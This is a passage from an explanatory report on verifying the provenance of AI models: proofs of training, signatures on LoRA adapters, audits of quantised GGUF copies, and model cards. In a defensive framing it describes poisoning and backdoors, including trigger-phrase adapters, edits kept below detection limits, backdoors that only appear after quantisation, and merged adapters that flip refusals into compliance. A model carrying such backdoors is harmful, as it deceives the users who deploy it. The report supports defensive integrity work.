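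Sharif's draft is an individual submission, not an adopted standard. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, is the only named author, and no IETF working group backs the draft. Version 00 is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October 2026 unless a newer version replaced it first.

OpenSSF has moved slowly towards a shared approach to recording provenance. In September 2025 it presented Atlas as an "emerging effort". *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026), a one-page summary of the OpenSSF group's position at the end of 2025, lists special interest groups on automated systems for securing software and on AI agents, but none on provenance. By May 2026 the group had put end-to-end model provenance first among five areas of work to discuss at Open Source Summit North America (2026), with Melara on the panel. The announcement described the goal of verifiable audit trails throughout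 a model's life, but did not mention Atlas or a specification. Provenance was well behind model signing, which already had a published specification.

### Proving the training instead of recording it

A verifier who doesn't want to trust Intel's chip or the monitoring software could check the training itself, most obviously by repeating it with the same data, code and starting weights and seeing whether the same final weights come out. This requires access to all three and enough money for a second run.

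The results would probably differ anyway, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU's many processors may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time, so two honest runs can end with different weights and entirely different hashes.

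With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer could keep the data and weights secret, but existing proofs are far too slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about eight years. Earlier systems also convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

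Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to check random samples of the GPU's actual arithmetic. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment

C = H(H(S) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀))

S is a secret specification of the model and the training procedure, D is the dataset and W₀ the starting weights. H is a hash function, R is the top hash of a Merkle tree, and ‖ joins values end to end. The auditor then picks some training examples at random, and the trainer proves that it ran a full training step on them as specified. Without this first proof, according to the paper, the commitment would be merely "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

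During the run, the trainer publishes hashes of six tables of intermediate results for every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network hashes the traffic between machines, because a trainer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor can then choose any step and ask about random entries in that step's tables. The trainer reruns the step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed procedure.

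The paper's figure is 4,605 entries per check. If a trainer has falsified 1% of a table, the chance that a check misses every false entry is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. Small changes are much harder to catch. If only one entry in a million is false, a check of the same size has less than a 0.5% chance of finding it, even if the auditor picks the right step. Sampling is therefore good evidence that the trainer did most of the work as promised, which matters for rules about computing power, but weaker evidence against a small, deliberate alteration.

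Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an extra cost of $2–10 million for a $100 million training run on a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Most of this comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. That slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, and they apply the same percentages to the larger model. The estimate excludes one common way of dividing a model among GPUs, for which a fixed order currently reduces communication speed by 64–89%. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a company training at this scale.

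The design covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, and only for dense models, which use all their weights on every piece of text. It doesn't yet extend to mixture-of-experts models (which use a fraction of their weights at a time), reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, so it leaves out much of current practice. The authors expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of derivatives during training, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated one, presumably meaning in the GPU's own arithmetic, since they credit earlier systems with something similar in simplified arithmetic. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

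### The same proof for different purposes

If all 13 problems were solved and the proof covered every number in every step, the clinic would know for certain that the procedure S, applied to the dataset D and the starting weights W₀, produced the weights it downloaded. It still wouldn't know whether the patients had consented. The proposed system can enforce some limits on data, such as a maximum share of documents that a public classifier flags, but a classifier can't determine from a letter whether its subject gave consent.

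The proof would show what the training objective was, but not what anyone wanted the model for. One company might train on the letters to save doctors time, and another might run exactly the same training to help an insurer find expensive patients. Both would get identical weights and could present identical proofs.

A trainer can also hide a harmful purpose in the data. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. With that many in a dataset of 15 million, an auditor who read 4,605 documents at random would have about a 7% chance of coming across one, and would then have to recognise it. The developer could truthfully prove that the training followed the stated procedure on the stated data, whether they had planted the poisoned documents or failed to notice them.

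## Adapters and fine-tuned models: who signs which change

A developer who starts from somebody else's model has much less to account for than one who trains a model from scratch. Usually the developer fine-tunes the model, as Google explains, which means training it further on examples from their own application. If this changes every weight, the new file mixes old work with new, and only someone who also has the old model can separate the two. Training an adapter instead keeps the new work in a separate file.

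### Two thin matrices

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the best-known kind of adapter. They leave a weight matrix W₀ as it is and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is small, typically between 4 and 32, and the constant α scales the addition. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the adapted model is identical to the base model before the first training step.

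A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. *LoRA* calls the dimensions d and k, but many later papers, such as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), write the count as r(d_in + d_out). Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer of the 350 GB GPT-3 with r = 4 and got a 35 MB file.

An adapter's small size limits the changes it can make. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. The product BA has a rank of at most r, so with r = 8 every column of the change is a mixture of the same eight columns. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful changes usually have low rank, and in their tests the adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better.

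An adapter is better suited to an author's signature than any other component. One team produced every number in the file, and the file is small enough to hash almost instantly. Users can also remove the adapter. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a command that switches the adapters off and runs the base model alone, so anyone can compare the model's answers to the same questions with and without the adapter. The same comparison for an ordinary layer would require another training run.

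The signature still identifies a team rather than its individual members, because A and B blend the team's training examples as thoroughly as any other matrix does. The file may also contain whole layers, such as the output layer, which Hugging Face's library can retrain and save alongside the thin matrices. These layers replace parts of the base instead of adding to them.

### The signature has to name the base

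An adapter works only in combination with a base model, and its effect depends on that base. Suppose a model gives each request a risk score and refuses if the score is above zero. The base scores a certain request at 3. An adapter trained to make the model friendlier happens to lower this score by 2, to 1, so the model still refuses. A newer version of the base scores the same request at 1, so the adapter lowers the score to −1 and the model complies. The adapter file is identical in both cases, so its signature is valid both times.

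A signer who wants to claim anything about behaviour therefore has to identify the exact base, and the reliable way is by its hash. Common adapter files give only a name. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* documents the files that the company's widely used PEFT library saves. Its example LoRA configuration names the base as "bert-base-uncased", leaves the field for the base's revision empty, and has no field for a hash. The shortest configuration that Hugging Face considers sufficient doesn't mention the base.

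When a user loads the adapter, the software fetches the base model by name. If the revision is empty, it fetches the main version, which the base model's owner can change at any time. The adapter's author can avoid this by setting the revision to a commit identifier, a hash that the version-control system computes to identify one fixed state of the model's repository. But the name can also be a path to a folder on the author's own disk, in which case a commit identifier doesn't help other users.

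An OMS signature on an adapter's folder covers the configuration file, which names the base model, but not the base model's weights. If the base model's owner publishes new weights under the same name, the adapter's signature still verifies. The adapter's author could add a text file with the base model's hashes to the folder before signing, so that the signature covers them too. But the loading software would ignore that file, so users would have to compare the hashes themselves.

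The author also has to hash the right base. Some training methods, such as PiSSA and OLoRA, alter the base's weights before training starts. Hugging Face's *Models* describes how to convert the result into an ordinary adapter for the unaltered base. Without this conversion, the adapter fits only the altered weights, and the hash of the published base would be the wrong one. Users cause a similar mismatch when they load the base in compressed form to save memory, because they then run the adapter on weights its author may never have tested.

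### Should a child's signature depend on its parent's?

Contributors to the model-signing project have discussed the same problem for all kinds of derived models, which they call children. One position is that a child's signature should be completely independent of its parent's. A fine-tuned or compressed model consists entirely of new files, so the parent's signature cannot verify any of them.

On this view, the lineage goes in a separate statement. ralphbean points to the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of, which can include the foundation model it came from. Keeping the lineage separate makes practical sense. Many parents have no signature to refer to, and a merged model has several parents. If a parent's producer withdrew its signature, a child that depended on that signature would fail verification even though the child's files had not changed.

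The case for chaining is that a separate record is easy to lose. The Coalition for Secure AI requires links between signed models at its second maturity level. In its example, if a model turns out to be biased, auditors could follow the signed claims back to a compromised data source or training step. A company could also reject any model trained on data it doesn't trust. Both uses fail if the link is missing. ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from its original training to Hugging Face and on to a corporate user's systems, and a file can get lost at each move.

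ralphbean's remedy for deleted records, a consumer who insists on them, is weak here, because someone who believes that a model is original has no reason to ask for a record of its parent. Chaining wouldn't help against a company that hides the parent, because the company could simply sign the child without naming one. It would help against a distributor who removes an honest author's record, since the child would no longer verify.

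The two designs are closer than the dispute suggests, because a bill of materials can contain the parent's hash and its author can sign it, creating a cryptographic link to the parent. They differ in whether the child should verify without the parent. For a fully fine-tuned model, independent verification seems the better choice, because the files work on their own and users will want to check them that way. This reasoning doesn't apply to an adapter, which cannot run without its base, so the adapter's signature should cover the base's hash.

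### Proving that a change is limited

A hash of the parent shows which model the child's signer named, but not that the child came from it or how much their weights differ. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) propose a way to prove that the difference is within a limit. The parent's provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment to their model's weights, which works like a hash but reveals nothing about them. A verifier, such as a regulator, sets a limit on the difference for each weight matrix, and the fine-tuner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the new weights are within those limits. The proof is useful only if some of the weights are secret, because anyone who has both models can calculate the difference directly.

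| Limit on the change | What it allows | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of at most 8 | A LoRA adapter with r = 8 | 4–10 KB per matrix | 5 ms |
| At most 100 changed weights | A small edit | 3–5 KB per block | 9 ms |
| Bounded overall size | Gentle retraining of a layer | 20–40 KB per layer | 14 ms |

A limit of zero changed weights amounts to a proof that the layer is untouched.

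The rank proof turns a matrix into a polynomial. Suppose the fine-tuner added 1 and 2 to the top row of a small matrix and 3 and 6 to the bottom row. The bottom row of the change is three times the top row, so the change has rank 1. Shang and colleagues use its entries as coefficients, which gives 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY. Because the rank is 1, this polynomial splits into a factor with only X and a factor with only Y, (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). The fine-tuner commits to both factors, and the verifier picks a random point, say X = 2 and Y = 5. At that point, the polynomial equals 1 + 10 + 6 + 60 = 77, and the product of the factors is 7 × 11 = 77.

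If the fine-tuner had actually added 7 instead of 6, the polynomial would give 87 and the check would fail. No other choice of parts would reliably pass, because none matches the new polynomial everywhere and the fine-tuner has to commit before learning the point. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096, the chance of a lucky match is below 2⁻²⁴³.

If a developer adds a rank-8 adapter to the base model and stores the sum in 16 bits, each entry is rounded, and the difference between the two files usually no longer has a rank of exactly 8. The fine-tuner would have to prove the rank claim about the unrounded weights, which differ slightly from those in the deployed file.

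To prove that only a few weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to a list of the changes. The verifier then draws a random multiplier for every weight, and the fine-tuner proves that the weighted sum of all the differences equals the weighted sum of the listed ones. An undeclared change would almost certainly break this equality.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the verifier in effect flips a coin for each entry to decide whether to add or subtract it, repeats this many times, and accepts if every total stays below a threshold. The test looks much weaker than Shang and colleagues claim. For a size limit of 0.05 and an error rate of 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion), their formulas give 33,272 rounds and a threshold of about 0.40, eight times the limit, while a typical total is about as large as the change itself. By their lemma, a change 10% over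 the limit would fail the test less than once in four million attempts, yet one version of the paper reports that the test almost certainly rejects changes that exceed the limit by more than 10%. The error seems to be in the proof, which treats an upper bound on the chance of a large total as a lower bound.

The same version reports proof sizes and running times for a model with 7 billion weights. The fine-tuner needs 8.2 minutes on one GPU to produce a combined proof of 3.8 MB, and the verifier needs 310 milliseconds to check it. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed 1 GB. The paper describes thousands of separate proofs at 5 to 14 milliseconds each, which would add up to far more than 310 milliseconds, so batching must save most of the checking time. For licensing reasons, the released materials contain synthetic weights in the shape of the real model. Synthetic weights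 are reasonable for measuring speed, which depends on the shape, but they can't show whether the limits separate honest fine-tuning from sabotage. Another version of the paper describes tests on synthetic benchmarks and on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

Shang and colleagues concede that an attacker who stays within the limits may still cause harm, but they argue that the limits make this harder because sabotage usually requires large changes or coordinated changes in several layers. This is not very reassuring for adapters, because an adapter with r = 8 has a rank of at most 8 whether its author trained it on polite answers or on fraud. Someone who shares an adapter can also train it to behave normally until a secret phrase appears in the input.

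The recommended limits are loose as well. If the verifier doesn't know the training method, Shang and colleagues suggest allowing twice the rank used in training, which leaves room for a second, undeclared adapter of the same rank. They also suggest allowing an overall size two to three times what legitimate training produces.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) instead proves the fine-tuning computation itself, while keeping the base model, the adapter and the training examples secret. This would tie an adapter to a training procedure, which a limit on rank or size doesn't do. A verifier who can't see the examples still has to rely on the trainer's account of what they were meant to teach.

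### Two adapters in one file

Developers often add an adapter to its base and save the result as one ordinary model, which runs a little faster. They can do the same with two adapters. Suppose that one firm publishes a signed adapter for billing questions and another publishes one for answering in French, both for the same base. In one small matrix, the billing adapter adds 2 and 1 to the top row and the French adapter adds 1 and 3 to the bottom row:

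| Change from the base | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 3 |

A third party merges two firms' signed adapters, adds the result to the base model's weights, and saves the sum as a new file. The new file's hash matches neither adapter's hash, so neither firm's signature applies to it.

Someone who has the base can subtract it to recover the table, but can't tell from the table which two adapters produced it. The same table could have come from one adapter that added 2 and 1 to the left column and another that added 1 and 3 to the right column. Those changes also have rank 1, and there are infinitely many other ways to split the table.

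A single adapter has a milder form of this problem. Anyone can double every number in B and halve every number in A. The product BA stays the same, and so does the model's behaviour, but the file has a new hash. A plagiarist could then put a valid signature on this copy. Anyone who multiplied out both adapters and compared the products would find that they match.

Hugging Face warns that users cannot unmerge a merged model, whereas Hu and colleagues describe recovering W₀ by subtracting BA. Both are right, because the subtraction requires a separate copy of the adapter. An investigator who has such a copy can check a model for signs of that adapter. If two unrelated rank-8 adapters were merged into a model, their sum normally has rank 16, and subtracting one of them lowers the rank to 8, apart from rounding. Subtracting an adapter that was not part of the merge would normally raise the rank.

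But an impostor who has the base and the merged model can also pass this test by splitting the total in some new way, calling one part an adapter and claiming to have trained it. Dates may settle the dispute, which the numbers can't. If the billing firm's signature is in a public log from before the merge, and the impostor has nothing older than the merge, the firm has a much stronger claim. Authors who expect others to merge their work therefore have a reason to sign and log each adapter before they release it.

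Merging can also produce behaviour that neither firm tested. Take the model that scores a risky request at 3, and suppose each adapter lowers the score by 2. With either adapter alone, the score is 1 and the model refuses, so both firms could truthfully sign a statement that it does. With both, the score is −1 and the model complies. Each firm is responsible for its own adapter, but someone else decided to combine them.

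That person is the natural signer of the merged model. A useful statement would list the hashes of the base and both adapters, the scale applied to each, and the version of the merging software. Unlike a claim about training, this statement takes little computation to check. Merging is only multiplication and addition, so anyone with the same inputs and software can repeat it on an ordinary computer, in the same order and with the same rounding, and compare the hashes.

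## Quantised copies: an audit of 198 popular downloads

Compressing a model, like merging two adapters, is a calculation that other people could in principle repeat. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at 198 of the most popular compressed models and found that no publisher had recorded enough for anyone else to repeat the compression and check the result.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 9 billion weights take up 18 GB. In Q4_K_M, a format that mostly uses 4-bit numbers, they take up about 5.4 GB, according to @IT's Japanese guide to model names, *Hugging FaceのローカルLLMモデル名「Q4_K_M」「A3B」の読み方と失敗しない選び方*. A quantised copy can therefore run on a laptop that couldn't hold the original. The guide calls Q4_K_M the de facto standard. People widely share quantised copies as GGUF files, the format of the open-source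 program llama.cpp. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, notes that llama.cpp also powers local AI tools such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan.

The account that publishes a copy often doesn't belong to the model's developer. @IT lists bartowski and unsloth among the many accounts that offer versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One exception is IBM, which converts and quantises its own Granite models with the automated process in IBM's *gguf*.

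The developer's OMS signature on the original model can't verify a quantised copy, or any other derived model. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one originally published, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). If a volunteer made the copy, this check can at most confirm that the file is the one the volunteer published.

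### Turning weights into codes

A quantiser (the word covers both the program and the person running it) divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale for each block. It then replaces every weight with a whole-number code, chosen so that the scale times the code is close to the weight. Suppose a block contains the four weights from the first section's matrix, the codes run from 0 to 7, and the program is comparing two scales:

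| Weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.06 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.42 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0009 in both cases, so the scales are tied, although three of the four codes differ.

A calibration file, which llama.cpp's users call an imatrix (short for importance matrix), can break the tie. Somebody makes one by running the model on sample text and recording how much each weight matters. If the first weight matters most, 0.06 is the better choice because it restores 0.12 exactly, and if the second matters most, 0.10 is better.

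Liu and Tsai write the whole process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantised file and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the number format for each tensor, C is the calibration file, and M covers the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights. E is the environment, meaning the release of the quantising program, the compiler that built it, the build settings and the type of processor. Anyone who tries to reproduce Q and gets any of these wrong may get different bytes.

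### None out of 198

Liu and Tsai took their approach from reproducible builds in ordinary software, where an outsider compiles the source code again and checks that the result matches the published program bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass this test. For models, Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate:

IVR = (files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit) / (files examined)

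They scored it with what they call a recorded-inputs protocol. To pass, a publisher must make the full-precision weights and any calibration file available, and record the quantising program's version and something about the environment. The protocol checks whether this information exists, without rebuilding anything.

In August 2026, the audit selected the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. It sampled one file from each, preferably in Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the header, the opening part that describes the file's contents.

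All 198 copies failed, so the IVR was 0/198. No header recorded the program's version or environment, because GGUF has no standard field for either. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists text fields for the name of the person who quantised the model, the web address of the source and the names of any parent models, but no field for a hash of the source weights. A publisher can type anything into the text fields.

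A publisher could still have put the missing details on the model card. Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards and found the llama.cpp release on 19, of which 18 came from two publishers' standard templates. One card gave some of the build settings, but no card named the compiler or the processor that the quantiser had used. Liu and Tsai also had AI agents try to refute the "not verifiable" verdict for 12 of the cards, and the agents failed every time.

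The zero measures record-keeping, and doesn't mean that anyone tampered with these files or that nobody could reproduce them. With no field for the environment, a score near zero was almost inevitable. For 148 repositories (75%), the weights and any calibration file were obtainable and only the version and environment record was missing. That count is generous because, for a fine-tuned model, it accepts the parent's weights, which are not the weights that were quantised. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111 (56%). Liu and Tsai did not establish that the environment affects the result for 44 of the 198 files, most of which are in formats that may not search for a scale.

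### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild some of the files. They chose four Qwen repositories from bartowski, who publishes the full-precision weights and calibration files and names the llama.cpp release on the card. From each repository they took one file in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, a simpler 8-bit format. Using only what the card disclosed, they could rebuild one of the eight files, which was in Q8_0.

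One setting missing from the card was the recipe. The label "Q4_K_M" didn't fully describe the three newer models, because bartowski had departed from the program's standard recipe, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8. Liu and Tsai could still read the actual formats from the header of the published file.

The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that lets the processor multiply and add in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it uses two operations, it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0, whereas a single operation gives 0.0001. This difference rarely matters, but when two scales are almost tied, as in the table above, it can determine which one is chosen and so change the codes for the whole block.

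For the smallest of the four models, which has 335 tensors, the number that matched the published Q4_K_M file on a computer with an ARM processor was:

| | Contraction on (the default there) | Contraction off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 140 | 260 |
| Publisher's recipe | 193 | 335 |

On x86 processors, which most PCs use, the program's ordinary build at that release already had contraction off. With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on ARM. Two of the ARM failures were harmless. One tensor in each file had some blocks containing only zeros, which the two kinds of processor stored with different codes, so the hashes differed even though the weights were numerically the same.

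The file that failed on both came from an older release, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds but did not find the one bartowski used. The closest matched 170 of 339 tensors.

These results also qualify the audit's count of zero. Three of the rebuilt files were among the 198 in the audit, and anyone could have reproduced them by reading the recipe from the header and guessing an ordinary x86 build. Nobody knows how many of the others could be reproduced the same way.

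The calibration file was harder to reproduce than the weights. Liu and Tsai downloaded the sample text that one card linked to, confirmed its hash, and ran the stated release on the same model. None of the 186 entries they calculated exactly matched the published one. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantising with the new file changed 141 of 335 tensors. Anyone checking a copy therefore needs the original calibration file, and its hash has to be on record.

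The rebuilds started from bartowski's full-precision GGUF file, which is itself a conversion of the developer's release. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one more Qwen model and got an identical file. But when they tried four times to rebuild the same model's quantised copy, they got three different results, none of which matched the published copy. So they did not trace any published copy all the way back to the developer's files.

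### Why not simply sign the compressed file?

Liu and Tsai argue that a quantiser's signature on Q would show who published the file, but that a quantiser who had planted a backdoor could sign it just as validly. Neither that signature nor the developer's signature on W would connect the two files. In the Coalition for Secure AI's terms, the quantiser would have made an integrity claim, whereas the user needs a provenance claim and some way to test it.

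The test is to recompute Q from W and compare hashes. This works only if honest people always get the same answer, since otherwise a cheat can blame the compiler for a mismatch. Rounding differences tend to be smaller than deliberate changes, but size doesn't reliably tell the two apart. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that a checker who allowed for the range of builds they tried would overlook up to about two million small changes scattered at random. Carefully placed changes were a worse problem, because Liu and Tsai could get the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by adjusting the numbers for a single word, while keeping every change below the size that would have raised suspicion.

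They therefore want quantisers to turn contraction off, so that there is one correct file and any edit changes its hash. This seems to have a negligible effect on the model's quality. On the one model they tested, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error.

The quantiser would then sign a manifest of everything that went into the file:

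| Entry | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | It fixes the starting point |
| Format of every tensor | A name like Q4_K_M leaves it open |
| Hash of the calibration file | A recalculated one differs |
| Program release and build settings | They affect rounding |
| Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | They travel in the same file and affect how it runs |

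The last entry matters because the rebuilding trial compared only weights, and an attacker can leave the weights unchanged. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports malicious GGUF files made this way.

Independent rebuilders would follow the manifest and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log. Ordinary users would read the reports instead of repeating the work. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy if somebody reads the log. Most of the parts already exist. The ggufpacker tool records these inputs for the files it makes and publishes proof that other machines can reproduce them. But no rule yet requires the right entries. Sharif's IETF draft, for example, includes a hash of the quantising program, but someone with a different kind of computer can't work out from the hash how to build an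 equivalent program.

Checking a random sample of blocks would be less work, but it has the same weakness as sampled checks on training. If someone has tampered with 100 of the roughly 27 million large blocks in a model with 7 billion weights, a checker needs to test about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Liu and Tsai prefer to rebuild the whole file.

### A faithful copy of a bad original

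A rebuild catches a quantiser who changes the weights during compression, but not anything that was wrong beforehand. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that malicious behaviour stays hidden until somebody converts them to GGUF. An honest quantiser would then produce the harmful copy, and every rebuilder would report a match. The match would still help an investigator by clearing the quantising step and shifting suspicion to whoever supplied the weights. That might still be the quantiser, since quantisers usually make their own full-precision conversion. Similarly, the calibration file's hash shows which file the quantiser used, but not whether it was benign.

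The audit covers one file format, and the trial tested one program running on ordinary processors. Other quantisation methods run on GPUs, where Liu and Tsai think exact rebuilding may be impossible and trusted hardware may have to attest to the process instead. The trial is also narrower than the audit because all the rebuilt files, including those of an IBM Granite model added as a check, came from one publisher, bartowski. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that bartowski discloses more than most publishers. The paper is a preprint, but its list of repositories and its scoring program are public, so others can repeat the count.

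A change proposed to llama.cpp in July 2026 would turn contraction off by default, but it was still waiting for approval in September. Lasn (2026) reports in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* that the program reached version 1.0.0 on 13 November. The summary of ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0*, which covers the library containing the quantising code, begins with the removal of outdated functions, support for another number format and faster processing. Even if the developers adopt the proposed change, it will help only with new files.

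Even a perfect rebuild would also not show whether the copy behaves as the developer said the original does. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's built-in protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same. The test results on the developer's model card are for W, and they apply to Q only if somebody has rerun the tests on Q.

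## Model cards and bills of materials as statements of intent

Most developers write down what a model is for in its model card. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Their card begins with the person or organisation that developed the model, followed by a section on intended use that covers the main uses, the main users and any uses that are out of scope. Their sample card for a smile-detection program listed finding smiling photos as an intended use. It listed inferring emotions as out of scope because people had labelled the training photos by how faces looked rather than how anyone felt.

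### Fields for a purpose and a name

A bill of materials puts this kind of information into fields that software can read. The two most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

CycloneDX gained a model-card section in 2023. It also has a field for authors, meaning people, but suggests naming a manufacturer instead if a component came from an automated process, a description that fits training. SPDX 3 added fields for AI in 2024. One of its required fields, "primary purpose", takes a value from a fixed list of software types. The natural choice for a model is "model", which doesn't state what the publisher intends the model to do.

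The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, agreed on 50 elements that a bill of materials for AI should contain, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48. These add to the general list for software, which CISA, the US agency, and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ANSSI, the French agency, describes the AI list as "minimum requirements" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), but the working group states that the elements are not mandatory.

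| Format | Where a purpose can go | Whom it can name |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 model card | Intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses | A person or organisation |
| CycloneDX | Intended users and use cases | People as authors, organisations as manufacturer or supplier |
| SPDX 3 | Domain of use, description of the application | A person, an organisation or a piece of software, as supplier |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Intended application area, model description | An "entity", with companies as the example |

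The G7 defines the element "intended application area" as the type of application in which the system is deployed, so it is less about intent than its name suggests. The developer's intended use for the model goes into a free-text description, along with the model's limitations and lineage. The element for the model's producer can list every company that took part in pre-training or fine-tuning, but only by name, so a reader can't tell which company did what.

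The G7 list does include a signature, but it is that of the bill's author, who may have had no part in making the model. An author without access to the model file is supposed to enter its hash as unknown. A bill can therefore have a valid signature and state a clear purpose without being tied to any particular weights.

### How much publishers fill in

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence. A search for safety-related keywords found safety information for 376. The search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer, and many cards contain only a phrase such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of any testing. A model's popularity was almost no help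 in predicting how much its card contained. The developer mattered more, and Meta and Google tended to write fuller cards than Alibaba's Qwen team.

How often studies find statements of purpose depends heavily on their method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found that roughly 60 listed out-of-scope uses and over 90 gave evaluation metrics. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The bills gave a licence for 73% of the models, datasets for 39% and technical limitations for 17%, but the intended-use field was empty in every bill. On average, only 19.5% of the model-card information was present.

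That last result can't accurately describe the cards. The same tool found no evaluation metrics in any of the 97,940 repositories, although *AI Transparency Atlas* found them in most of its much smaller sample. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. It is more plausible that many developers write a purpose in prose and the tool fails to copy it into the bill. The omission still matters to a company whose software reads only the bill.

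A filled field may also be worthless. Nearly every bill contained a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The 269 models that shared the top completeness score, 68.7 out of 100, included many quantised copies in GGUF format, yet every copy in that format failed Liu and Tsai's audit. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the completeness of manually inspected cards and the performance of the models.

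Some developers go beyond listing out-of-scope uses and publish an acceptable use policy, which forbids certain uses. Chae and colleagues found such a policy on 106 of the 500 cards. They left out Qwen's policy because the cards and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use the model for anything, so Chae and colleagues doubt that a separate policy could override it. The licence itself may be legally weak, because open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and as the first section explained, it is hard to find one for a layer of weights. No court has settled whether weights qualify for copyright, but Chae and colleagues think they are less likely to qualify than source code.

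### Why suppliers leave things out

Friedman and Leiserson give several reasons why bills of materials for AI are still rare. CycloneDX and SPDX have plenty of fields, but nobody has agreed on the minimum a supplier should fill in, so customers don't know what to ask for and toolmakers don't know what to build. Few customers or regulators demand a bill of materials. Many of the largest commercial developers also treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the information is missing for some of the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps explicitly as "known unknowns".

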